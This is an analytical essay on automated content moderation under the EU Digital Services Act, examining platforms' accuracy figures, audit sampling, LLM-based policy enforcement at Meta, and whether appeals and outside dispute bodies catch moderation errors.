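A high automated share would worry critics less if the software made few mistakes. The new reports give figures for this, which the platforms calculate themselves. Besides precision and recall, they include accuracy, the fraction of all items, harmless ones included, that the system judged correctly. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall values for the second half of 2025:

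| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube (adverts) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

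Facebook's precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.52 are compatible. Suppose users publish a billion posts, of which one million break the rules. With a recall of 0.52, the software catches 520,000 of them and misses 480,000. With a precision of 0.96, it removes about 542,000 posts in total, about 22,000 of them wrongly. The 480,000 missed posts don't lower the precision, because precision is calculated only from the posts the software removes.

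Misses are even harder to see in the accuracy figure. In this example the software makes about 502,000 mistakes in a billion judgements, so it is right 99.95 percent of the time, but a program that removed nothing would still be right 99.9 percent of the time. When violations are rare, an accuracy close to 100 percent is almost no evidence of good moderation.

YouTube's recall for user content is 0.0015, which taken literally means that its software caught 1,500 out of a million violating items. At YouTube's precision, the software would have removed about 1,740 items in all, most of them correctly. The other 998,500 violating items did not necessarily stay online. If YouTube's software usually passes suspicious videos to people and rarely removes them alone, and if the company counted every violation that a person removed as a miss for the software, the tiny recall would reflect heavy use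 of human reviewers. The company may also have calculated the figure differently. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the gap between 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for adverts raises questions about what the numbers mean.

Under the regulation, platforms report the recall of "automatically removed content", but recall depends just as much on the violating posts that software did not remove, and each platform decides which of those to count. A company could count every violation on the service, every violation that anyone later found, or only the violations among posts that its classifier examined. The last method would usually give the highest recall. Platforms must describe their method, but they need not use the same one, so Facebook's 0.52 may come from a more demanding test than TikTok's 0.938.

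Meta publishes another precision figure that is less favourable than the one in its EU reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals worldwide at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, which means about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026 the averages were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures do not contradict the EU ones, because they cover removals in general while the EU figures cover automated systems. The difference shows how much a company's apparent error rate can depend on which decisions are counted.

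### A smaller share of a larger total

The human share of moderation decisions can fall while people make more of them. Suppose people make 40 percent of a platform's 100 million decisions in one year, and 15 percent of its 400 million decisions some years later. Human decisions have risen from 40 million to 60 million, and software decisions from 60 million to 340 million. The platform may have been hiring moderators the whole time, even though their share of decisions fell by more than half.

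The share of decisions made by people matters more to a user who wants a person to judge their post, because it gives the chance that this will happen. The number of decisions people make is the better guide to whether the company still employs enough experienced staff to notice when its software goes wrong, since a team that makes 60 million decisions a year sees plenty of new slang and new scams. Neither figure measures how good the decisions are. If the same staff had to make those 60 million decisions in the time they once had for 40 million, they would have a third less time for each one.

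The automated share is a poor guide to how many moderators a platform employs. TikTok had by far the highest share of the eight platforms, yet AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, describes a study covering September 2023 to January 2024 in which TikTok reportedly employed the most moderators of the platforms compared.

The number of decisions involving a person can also fall while the fully automated share stays the same, as may have happened at TikTok. It filed about 1.85 million statements a day in the first 100 days and about 0.92 million a day in the second half of 2025. The fully automated share hardly changed, so the number of decisions involving a person fell from roughly 150,000 to 80,000 a day. But missing statements could explain much of this drop, because TikTok's entries for 2025 have large gaps. It filed nothing on 36 days, and its report lists 259 million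 actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, while the database has 169 million.

### Posts that people review and leave up

Platforms file a statement of reasons only when they restrict something, so the database has no entry when a moderator reviews a reported post and finds it acceptable. The video of the speech in Pakistan's parliament went through three rounds of human judgement, but a case like it would not appear in the database because Meta left the video up. The database therefore omits the human work behind decisions to leave content up. This work is especially relevant to oversight because overruling false alarms is one of a human reviewer's main tasks.

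The size of the distortion depends on how often people leave posts up. Suppose that in one month software removes 1.8 million posts by itself, and people review another million, removing 200,000 and leaving 800,000 up. The database would contain two million statements, one for each removal, and people would have made 10 percent of those decisions. If we count every post that software removed or a person reviewed, people made one million of 2.8 million decisions, or 36 percent.

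A critic could lower the figure by also counting the posts that software scans and finds nothing wrong with, since that is a judgement too. If software scanned a billion posts in the same month, the human share of all judgements would be about 0.1 percent. All three percentages describe the same month and the same staff, so a human share gives very little information unless the writer says which judgements it covers.

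The transparency reports fill a small part of the gap. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and the reports' template includes the number of these notices that software handled alone and the number handled without software, whatever the outcome. But these notices are a minor part of moderation. Facebook's report lists about 155,000 actions resulting from notices in the second half of 2025, compared with 172 million that the company took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions.

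### What a usable measure would need

To show how much human evaluation remains, a platform would have to count reviews instead of restrictions. For each item that somebody reported or software flagged, it would record whether a person looked at it before the decision took effect, whether that person could change the outcome, and what they decided, including decisions to leave the post alone. These records would distinguish a moderator who studies a post for five minutes from an auditor who never sees it, both of which "partially automated" now covers. The platform would publish the number of reviews and the hours spent on them next to the percentages, break them down by content type and language, and keep the definitions fixed from year to year. Otherwise, a new definition or a flood of spam could look like a change in human involvement.

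Counting reviews would still not show whether people can find the software's mistakes. For that, the platform needs to audit samples of both the posts the software removed and the posts it left up. The sample of removed posts measures precision and takes little work to review, because every post in it is relevant. The sample of posts left up is needed to measure recall, and it takes much more work because violations are so rare. Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.08 percent, reviewers would have to check the content seen in about 1.25 million randomly chosen views to find 1,000 views of violating content. Platforms can reduce the work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but they then depend on software to identify those posts.

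The expense gives companies a reason to automate the measurement as well. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI could improve the estimates because it can judge far larger samples than people can. However, if the model that measures violations misses the same types of abuse as the models that remove them, the published figure will omit that abuse too. Meta could test for this by having people judge a random part of the sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and it could publish how often they disagree with the model.

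## The reply that people still set policy, audit samples and hear appeals

People could stay in control of a platform while software made nearly every decision on it, but they would have to write the rules, check enough decisions to know how often the software was wrong, and have the authority to change or stop it. Those who take this view accept that people now do a smaller share of the reviewing, but they deny that this share measures control. A water company, for example, sets limits for contaminants, tests samples and shuts a main when a sample fails. Few people would call that supply unsupervised, even though the company doesn't test every glass its customers drink.

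Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's plans in much the same way. People will write the policies, design and train the models, measure their performance, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its judgments with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Afterwards, staff track the model's accuracy and adjust it if problems arise. Meta mentions a human final decision only for appeals against disabled accounts.

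Meta doesn't say how many people work in these roles, how many decisions they recheck, or who can halt a model that performs badly. Its division of labour could provide real oversight or very little, depending on those details.

### Judging the system instead of the post

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, gave this view a detailed legal defence. Douek argued that regulators and many scholars picture moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another. They therefore try to make platforms accountable by giving users a litigant's rights, such as notice, reasons and an appeal. Douek called the result accountability theatre, because correcting individual mistakes doesn't change a platform's most important decisions, which its staff make before anyone posts anything. These include how aggressively to enforce a rule, which posts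 to recommend, and whether other departments can overrule the moderators.

In an interview about the paper on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek gave the example of Facebook's ban on adverts for masks early in the pandemic, which also blocked volunteers who were making them. An appeal could restore one volunteer's post, but it couldn't settle whether Facebook should let more counterfeit masks through or block more volunteers. Douek had already described enforcement at this scale as a matter of probability, in which some error is inevitable, in *Governing Online Speech* (2021).

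A platform can express such a choice as a threshold. Let P be the probability that a post breaks the rule, a the harm of removing a harmless post, and b the harm of leaving a violation up. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the post alone when P × b is greater than (1 − P) × a, or in other words when:

P > a / (a + b)

If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed violation, the software should remove a post only when P, the probability that the post breaks the rules, is above 0.75. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold drops to 0.1. Software can estimate P, but someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and that person influences millions of decisions without reading any of the posts.

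Platforms do make choices of this kind. Before some elections and at times of unrest, Facebook used what it called break-glass measures, enforcing its rules more rigorously and slowing the spread of posts. Platforms say they don't do this all the time because it catches more harmless speech. Douek told Hendrix that the trade-off might be reasonable, but that outsiders had no data to check it.

Douek also wanted to separate the people who enforce the rules from departments with other interests, because reporting on Facebook had described lobbyists and growth teams interfering in enforcement decisions. At a company where that happens, people do control moderation, but that control is in the hands of people who shouldn't have it.

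European law may allow platforms to replace much of their review of individual decisions with oversight of the whole system. The DSA requires them to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), read this as a duty to supervise the complaint system rather than to have a person look at every complaint. They would rather have a small, well-paid team of experts study representative samples than have thousands of overworked moderators glance at everything, since such moderators tend to defer to the software. But they think users who lose a whole account should generally be able to reach a person.

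In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replied to Douek, who had treated Klonick's earlier work as part of the misleading picture. Klonick denied that scholars had ever described moderation so narrowly. More importantly for oversight, Klonick argued that individual decisions are part of the system, and that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undo protections that users had only recently won. This objection is sound. Douek accepted that single errors can be a first sign of systemic failure, and a complaint may reveal a type of mistake that no auditor had thought to look for. But the objection is a reason to keep appeals alongside audits, and it does not refute the claim that people can oversee a system without judging most of its cases.

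### From a written rule to a model's instruction

Before language models, many people worked on a rule before it was enforced. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by researchers at Spotify, describes how platform-wide principles became policies for particular products and then detailed guidelines for annotators, the people who label examples. Annotators tried the guidelines on invented and borderline cases and reported what was unclear. With a language model, somebody rewrites the policy as a prompt, usually with category names and definitions, and perhaps some examples. Staff then run the prompt on posts people have already judged, examine where the model disagrees with them, and reword the prompt.

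Policy writers who can change a rule by editing a sentence have a great deal of power. The change isn't quite as quick as it looks, because the platform still has to draft, evaluate and try out the new wording, as Neumann and colleagues point out.

Even when people write the policy, the model's decisions determine part of what it means in practice. A rule might allow nudity "to raise awareness" of a disease without making clear whether that covers a clinic's advert or a joke with a health warning attached. Human moderators also have to interpret such phrases, but when they disagree, the policy team learns that the rule is unclear. A single model may apply the phrase the same way every time, so the rule seems clear even though nobody at the company chose that interpretation.

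The Spotify researchers measured how much the wording of a prompt can affect moderation. They took requests that users had typed to create playlists, which moderators had labelled as harmless or as breaking a particular rule, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classify them. They varied the style of the policy but kept its content essentially the same. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and wordy prose the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but the model's verdicts on some requests differed between them.

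Two prompts that are each wrong about 21 percent of the time could agree on every item or disagree on as many as 42 percent. A manager who looked only at the accuracy figures would see no reason to prefer either prompt, although the choice would decide the outcome for some users. Newer models may well be less sensitive to punctuation. A platform can find out if someone thinks to run both prompts on the same posts and count the disagreements.

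A moderator who meets a case that the rule's writers never imagined can ask what to do, whereas a model will usually produce a verdict, which then enters the records as an ordinary application of the policy. The platform can tell the model to pass unfamiliar posts to a person, but this works only if the model recognises them as unfamiliar. Neumann and colleagues argue that models rely on past language and its context, so people have to keep up with how usage changes. But Meta says its newer systems can follow rapidly changing slang and code words. Even if Meta is right, deciding whether the rule ought to cover a new expression is a separate task from understanding it.

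A threshold's effect can also change without anyone rewriting the policy. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If a new model tends to give higher probabilities than the one it replaces, a threshold of 0.9 will remove more posts, even with the same prompt. Meta said in March that it was changing only how it enforced its Community Standards, not the standards themselves. But a change in enforcement can have the same effect on a borderline post as a change in the rule.

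Over time, the model may influence the policy. Both *Policy-as-Prompt* and Neumann and colleagues warn that companies and communities may come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily over rules that depend on context. Neither measured this effect, but it is plausible, since a policy team that has to show good accuracy figures has a reason to drop the exceptions that lower them. People would then still write every rule, but the software's limits would narrow what they were willing to write.

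Writing policy therefore gives people control only if they also check how the model applies it. The Spotify researchers recommend recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it, as programmers do with code. That record would help staff find which edit came before a sudden rise in mistakes, but they need audits to notice the rise.

### How a small sample can check millions of decisions

The case for audits rests on the fact that a random sample can measure the error rate of a billion decisions about as well as that of a million. The usual formula for the size of the sample is:

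n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here n is the number of decisions in the audit sample, p is the error rate the auditors expect, and m is the margin of error they will accept. Estimates from repeated random samples vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of that rate. The auditors get the formula by setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to m and solving for n.

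With an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of one percentage point, the sample size n is 3.8416 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. The formula leaves out the total number of decisions, which makes a difference only when the total is small. Correcting for the total gives a sample of about 1,540 for 10,000 decisions, about 1,820 for a million and about 1,825 for a billion.

At a minute per post, one person can finish the audit in about 30 hours. Reducing the margin of error to half a percentage point would require checking four times as many decisions. A software change could also take far longer to check than a post.

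Meta uses this kind of sampling. According to its *Precision* (2025), people label samples of the content it has acted on, and Meta reports the result as a range with 95 percent confidence. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break a tie. At the error rate of about 9 percent that Meta reported for Facebook in mid-2026, a sample of about 3,150 items would give a margin of error of one percentage point. The Oversight Board had earlier complained that Meta published nothing to demonstrate its audits, so the worldwide precision figures are an improvement. But the Board had asked specifically about automated removals, and Meta's figures combine decisions by software and people.

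With an audit like this, auditors can measure the error rate, see which rule causes most of the mistakes, have the prompt or threshold changed, and draw a new sample to check whether the change worked. A large staff of ordinary moderators can't do this, because a moderator who handles hundreds of posts a day may notice some strange decisions but can't tell whether they are typical. If the auditors have the authority to insist on changes, a few dozen of them could correct a system that makes billions of decisions. This is the best reason to think that oversight can survive a steep fall in the human share of review.

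### Mistakes that an audit can miss

Audit samples are much less likely to catch rare, grave errors. Douek told Hendrix that footage from Ukraine could serve as evidence in war crimes trials, though moderation software might flag it as gory. A platform might accept thousands of wrongly removed jokes but want to be sure it almost never destroys evidence of this kind. If such an error occurred once in 100,000 decisions, a sample of 1,825 decisions would have less than a 2 percent chance of containing even one.

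If auditors find no grave errors in a sample of n decisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors is below some value q only if a rate of q would have given them at most a 5 percent chance of finding none. This requires (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so for small q, n must be about 3/q. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, auditors must check about 300,000 decisions and find no grave errors. If they find one, they need about 474,000 checks in total for the same confidence. Even then, a platform that makes 100 million decisions could be making up to 1,000 of these errors.

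| What the auditors want to establish | Random decisions to re-judge |
|---|---|
| An error rate near 5%, within one point | 1,825 |
| An error rate near 5%, within half a point | 7,300 |
| An error rate near 5% in each of 80 languages, within one point | 146,000 |
| Grave errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions, if they find none | About 300,000 |

A large company could afford 300,000 checks. At a minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, or somewhat less than three years of one person's work. But the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model, and a grave error may take more than a minute to recognise. It makes more sense to search for grave errors directly, for example by sampling heavily from war zones or testing the model on difficult cases that experts have collected, though this works only for dangers that someone has thought of.

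Mistakes also tend to cluster, unlike contaminants in well-mixed water. A random sample of 1,825 decisions would include about 91 in a language that accounts for 5 percent of them. If the software got a fifth of those wrong, the auditors' estimate for that language would have a margin of about eight points, which is rough but good enough to raise an alarm. A language with 0.1 percent of the decisions would contribute about two, and the auditors could learn almost nothing from them. They could solve this by drawing a separate sample for each language. Doing so for 80 languages would cost Meta little, but the company would need auditors who can read them all.

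Errors can also cluster in time. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals during a very brief period in late 2025. If they had doubled for two days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 2 percent, too little for an ordinary audit to detect. Meta did notice the problem, which is modest evidence that it relies on more than a quarterly sample.

If auditors sample only removed posts, a platform could raise its removal threshold until it removed only the most blatant ones. Its audited error rate would fall even as more abuse stayed up.

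More sampling cannot remove errors in the auditors' own judgement, because the error rate is measured against that judgement. If 5 percent of removals are wrong, and auditors misjudge 4 percent of both the correct and the wrong removals, they will report an error rate of about 8.6 percent, however large the sample. A majority vote of three auditors would bring the figure down to about 5.4 percent, but only if they make their mistakes independently. The vote will not correct a misreading of the rule that all three have learned.

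Meta's own reports show how much its estimates can change when reviewers label samples differently. Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views on Instagram to 0.09–0.11 percent at the end of 2025. It said the figure appeared to rise because it had improved reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. The estimate grew by about half without any evidence that users were seeing more of this material. Meta had given largely the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter. The new labels may well be better than the old ones, but anyone comparing the figures over time could mistake a change in labelling for a change on the platform.

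### Meta's accuracy claims and its employees' account

Meta is the obvious test of whether human policy-setting, audits and appeals work in practice. In November 2026 it told the Guardian, in a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. The Financial Times reported similar figures in June, which according to heise came from internal tests.

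Changing the threshold usually improves one of these two figures at the expense of the other, so an improvement in both suggests that the models are better at telling violations from harmless posts. Meta reported stronger results from early tests in one area, adult sexual solicitation, where it said AI systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and reduced mistakes by more than 60 percent. If the 60 percent and the 13 percent are comparable, the average improvement in other areas must have been smaller than 13 percent, and some areas may have got worse.

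However, "13 percent fewer" is a relative figure, and Meta did not give the human moderators' error rate. If they were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7 percent. The statement also did not give results by language or explain who decided which answers were right. Moderators with demanding quotas make mistakes that they might avoid with more time, so software that is slightly more accurate than they are may still be worse than a careful reviewer.

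Meta's regular reports offer some independent support for its claim because they measure decisions on the live platform instead of in a test. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the middle of 2026, average precision barely changed on Facebook and rose by a few points on Instagram. Over much the same period, Meta reportedly handed about half of its human review requests to language models. If the models had been removing harmless posts on a vast scale, these averages should have fallen. But the averages cover all kinds of enforcement, so they could hide a serious decline in precision on the cases that people used to handle, which are far fewer than those that older software was already deciding.

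Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026. This fall is harder to interpret because part of it could come from a new method of measurement. Meta had said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring such material.

Employees gave the Guardian a very different account. According to Harrison Dupré, they complained that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Affected users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed. The phrase "skeleton teams", which Heer quotes, comes from the same account.

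These employees cannot tell us how often the models are wrong, because they mostly see the cases that went badly, and people who have watched their colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Meta's averages are better evidence about the overall error rate, even though Meta calculated them itself. But employees are well placed to know whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers when they report a fault. A company could have an excellent estimate of its error rate and too few people left to act on it.

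Both accounts can also be true, because software can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more in less common languages. Meta's figure could then be correct even if an employee rightly said that moderation had become much worse in Swahili or Burmese.

It is unclear which people Meta has cut. If they did only routine review, the company could still write careful policies and run good audits without them. But Meta tests new models against its most experienced reviewers, and reviewers gain experience by reviewing. One employee told the Guardian that human reviewers were essential for "nuanced decisions and policy decisions", which suggests that routine work and oversight are less clearly divided inside the company than in its public statements. In the Financial Times report that heise summarises, insiders also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta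 rejected that criticism.

Shortly after the March announcement, Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish the results of its tests across different cultures and conflict zones, regularly audit actual performance, and accept independent oversight whether people or AI did the moderating. Error rates for each language would do much to show whether the employees are right about nuance. To show that its remaining staff can still control the models, Meta would also have to publish which faults people found in its audits, how long they took to fix them, and whether they ever stopped a model from being deployed.

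## Whether appeals and outside reviewers catch what automated moderation gets wrong

Appeals can uncover mistakes that a platform's auditors never sample, because the person who appeals knows the post and has a reason to complain. Users in the European Union appeal tens of millions of moderation decisions a year, and platforms reverse many of them. But appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody notices and disputes, and an outside reviewer needs access to the post to judge a decision.

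### Ways to challenge a decision

The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions and limits on earning money from their posts (Council of the EU, 2022). Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform has to give reasons for its answer and tell users how else they can challenge the decision.

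A user can go to a dispute body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified to settle these cases out of court. The user pays little or nothing, and the body normally has to decide within 90 days. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose its decision on the platform. Users of Meta's platforms can also ask the Oversight Board to take their case, as the Brazilian user did, but it hears very few cases. A user can also go to court at any stage. A court can issue a binding order, but a lawsuit over one post is rarely worth the time and money.

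Article 20(6) of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman argued in Verfassungsblog that people need only supervise the complaint system. They relied partly on one of the law's explanatory recitals, under which complaint systems, rather than individual complaints, must be "subject to human review".

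The article itself supports a stricter reading, because it refers to the reasoned decision that each complainant receives. On that reading, software could never reject a complaint alone. But even this rule would not guarantee a careful review, since a person who approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds has arguably taken part in the decision.

### What a 30 percent reversal rate means

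In two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. This did far more for the people affected than an audit could have, because re-judging a sample of 1,825 decisions directly corrects perhaps a hundred posts.

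The total also makes human review of every appeal look more practical than Griffin and Stallman suggest. At a minute each, 165 million appeals would take 2.75 million hours, or the work of about 850 full-time reviewers for two years, spread across all the platforms. Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Griffin and Stallman. Five minutes per appeal would require over 4,000 reviewers, plus more to cover every language and handle sudden surges, which would be expensive but possible. Their argument about quality is stronger, since a reviewer with one minute per case may simply confirm the software's decision.

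The 30 percent figure does not mean that 30 percent of moderation decisions were wrong. Let e be the fraction of all decisions that are wrong, w the chance that a user appeals a wrong decision, and r the chance that a user appeals a correct one. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, then:

reversal rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

If users are equally likely to appeal wrong and correct decisions, a reversal rate of 30 percent means that 30 percent of all decisions were wrong. If users are four times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, the error rate is about 10 percent, and if they are forty times as likely, it is about 1 percent. The error rate could also be above 30 percent if wronged users tend not to appeal while spammers appeal everything.

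A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube rejected about 78 percent of appeals against video removals in the last quarter of 2019, and Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) treated this as a failing. The reviewers may have been too reluctant to overturn their colleagues, or most of the removals may have been correct. To find out, someone outside the appeals team would have to judge a sample of the rejected appeals.

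Posts that a platform wrongly leaves up are even less likely to appear in these figures. A platform notifies people when it removes their posts, and they usually want them back. But when software misses a threat or a scam, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, and the intended victim may never see it. Someone has to report the post before there is a decision to appeal. A platform's reversal rate could therefore stay low even if its software missed a great deal of abuse.

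The Commission's total also combines human and automated decisions, so it cannot show which kind produced more of the mistakes. Evidence from a platform that suddenly replaced much of its human review with software helps answer that question.

### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software sent suspicious videos to human reviewers, who found each quarter that millions of them broke no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the company began sending many of its review teams home in March 2020, it let the software remove many more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It could have had the software flag only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, but that would have left more violations online.

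YouTube accepted the most mistakes in violent extremism and child safety, where removals of suspected content more than tripled. To limit the harm to people who made videos, it assigned extra staff to appeals. It also generally did not issue strikes, which can eventually lead to a user losing their channel, for videos removed by software alone, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

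Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of appeals and reinstatements in the first two quarters of 2020. With Engadget's figures for the end of 2019, they show what happened before and after the change:

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reversal rate | Reinstated videos as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
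| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals rose by 87 percent, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. Users appealed slightly under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so a greater willingness to appeal does not explain why reinstatements grew faster than removals. The share of removals that were wrong probably about doubled. The true increase could have been larger, because users who received no strike had less reason to appeal. It could also have been smaller, if the staff handling appeals became more lenient because they knew that software had made many of the removals.

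The appeals could have restored only part of what the software wrongly removed. If 5 percent of the 11.4 million removals were wrong, that was 570,000 videos, and the 161,000 reinstatements corrected just over a quarter of them. If 10 percent were wrong, the reinstatements corrected about one in seven. YouTube did not publish the true rate, but the Financial Times reported that "a significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020). Many owners may not have cared enough to appeal, since 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

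By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Mohan said the company relied on trained people for subtler decisions, such as those about hate speech or medical misinformation. YouTube planned to put returning reviewers where they would make the most difference, which did not necessarily restore the earlier division of work.

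The episode supports the view that people can keep control of moderation, because YouTube gave software more authority, reversals rose sharply, and the company moved some work back to people within months. But YouTube had only sent its reviewers home, so it did not have to rebuild their teams. Its software was also much weaker than the language models of 2026, so the doubling of the reversal rate does not predict what would happen if a platform made the same change now.

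Figures for a later quarter show that the reversal rate can be misleading on its own. Google's *Transparency Report* lists about 9.46 million YouTube removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements, a reversal rate of 15 percent. Yet reinstatements were 0.8 percent of removals, slightly more than at the start of 2020, when the reversal rate was 25 percent. The reversal rate fell because users appealed about twice as large a share of removals, and YouTube rejected most of the additional appeals. A senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers each YouTube appeal, a safeguard that Article 20(6) does not clearly require.

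### When platforms withhold the content

Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body that hears cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its experts check whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 of them eligible. It overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of the cases where it could examine the content. The results differed by type of dispute:

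| Dispute | Eligible cases | Cases decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Most were ineligible, for example because they concerned hacked accounts or lacked necessary information. The centre could examine the relevant content in fewer than 3 percent of the eligible requests.

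The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules before the suspension, but they usually do not send it. Sometimes they reply that they cannot find the post, although the user has supplied the details that the platforms agreed would identify it. Other times they send something of little use, such as the user's profile biography. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

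If the platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72 percent of all its decisions. These default decisions do not assess whether the platform was right, so counting them as reversals would badly overstate how often the centre's experts found a mistake, raising its overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent. They also do not oblige the platform to restore anything, so a user can remain locked out even after winning by default.

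Access to evidence explains much of the difference between the types of dispute. If a post is still online, the centre can often open it through a link from the person who complained. Once a platform has removed a post or suspended an account, usually only the platform still has the evidence. A right to independent review is therefore weakest where the platform has taken the most drastic action, unless the law also makes the platform hand over the material. The same would apply to AI-produced work. To judge a disputed code change, an outside expert would need the change itself, the instructions given to the AI agent and enough of the surrounding program to understand the effects, not just a company's statement that the change had passed review.

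Neither the 59 percent nor the Commission's 30 percent is an error rate. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts that platforms had left up, roughly half of those the centre could examine. They looked for violations and chose which cases to send, so a high overturn rate was likely. The rate for digiQ, a Slovak association, was 84 percent.

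However, most of digiQ's cases concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. Organised complainants can find such gaps in small languages, which a worldwide audit sample would barely cover, and they can report posts on behalf of people who would not do so themselves. The centre used examples from all three groups in its contribution to an EU report on systemic risks, so individual complaints can also help regulators find patterns.

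The platforms usually did not correct the mistakes the centre found. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases, but knew of only a handful that they had carried out. In March 2026 another organisation, Vigilia Tech, reported racist abuse of football players on Instagram after a Champions League match. The centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had examined, but several of the posts stayed online. Some individual users did better. Facebook restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the dispute began, and TikTok accepted a decision to reverse a Romanian user's suspension.

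### The Oversight Board on bans and language models

Meta has given the Oversight Board access that Appeals Centre Europe lacks, but Meta also decides some of what the Board can review. The Board's first ruling on a permanently disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account but criticised the company for not acting sooner. Meta dealt with the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and most people whom software fails to protect have no such contacts.

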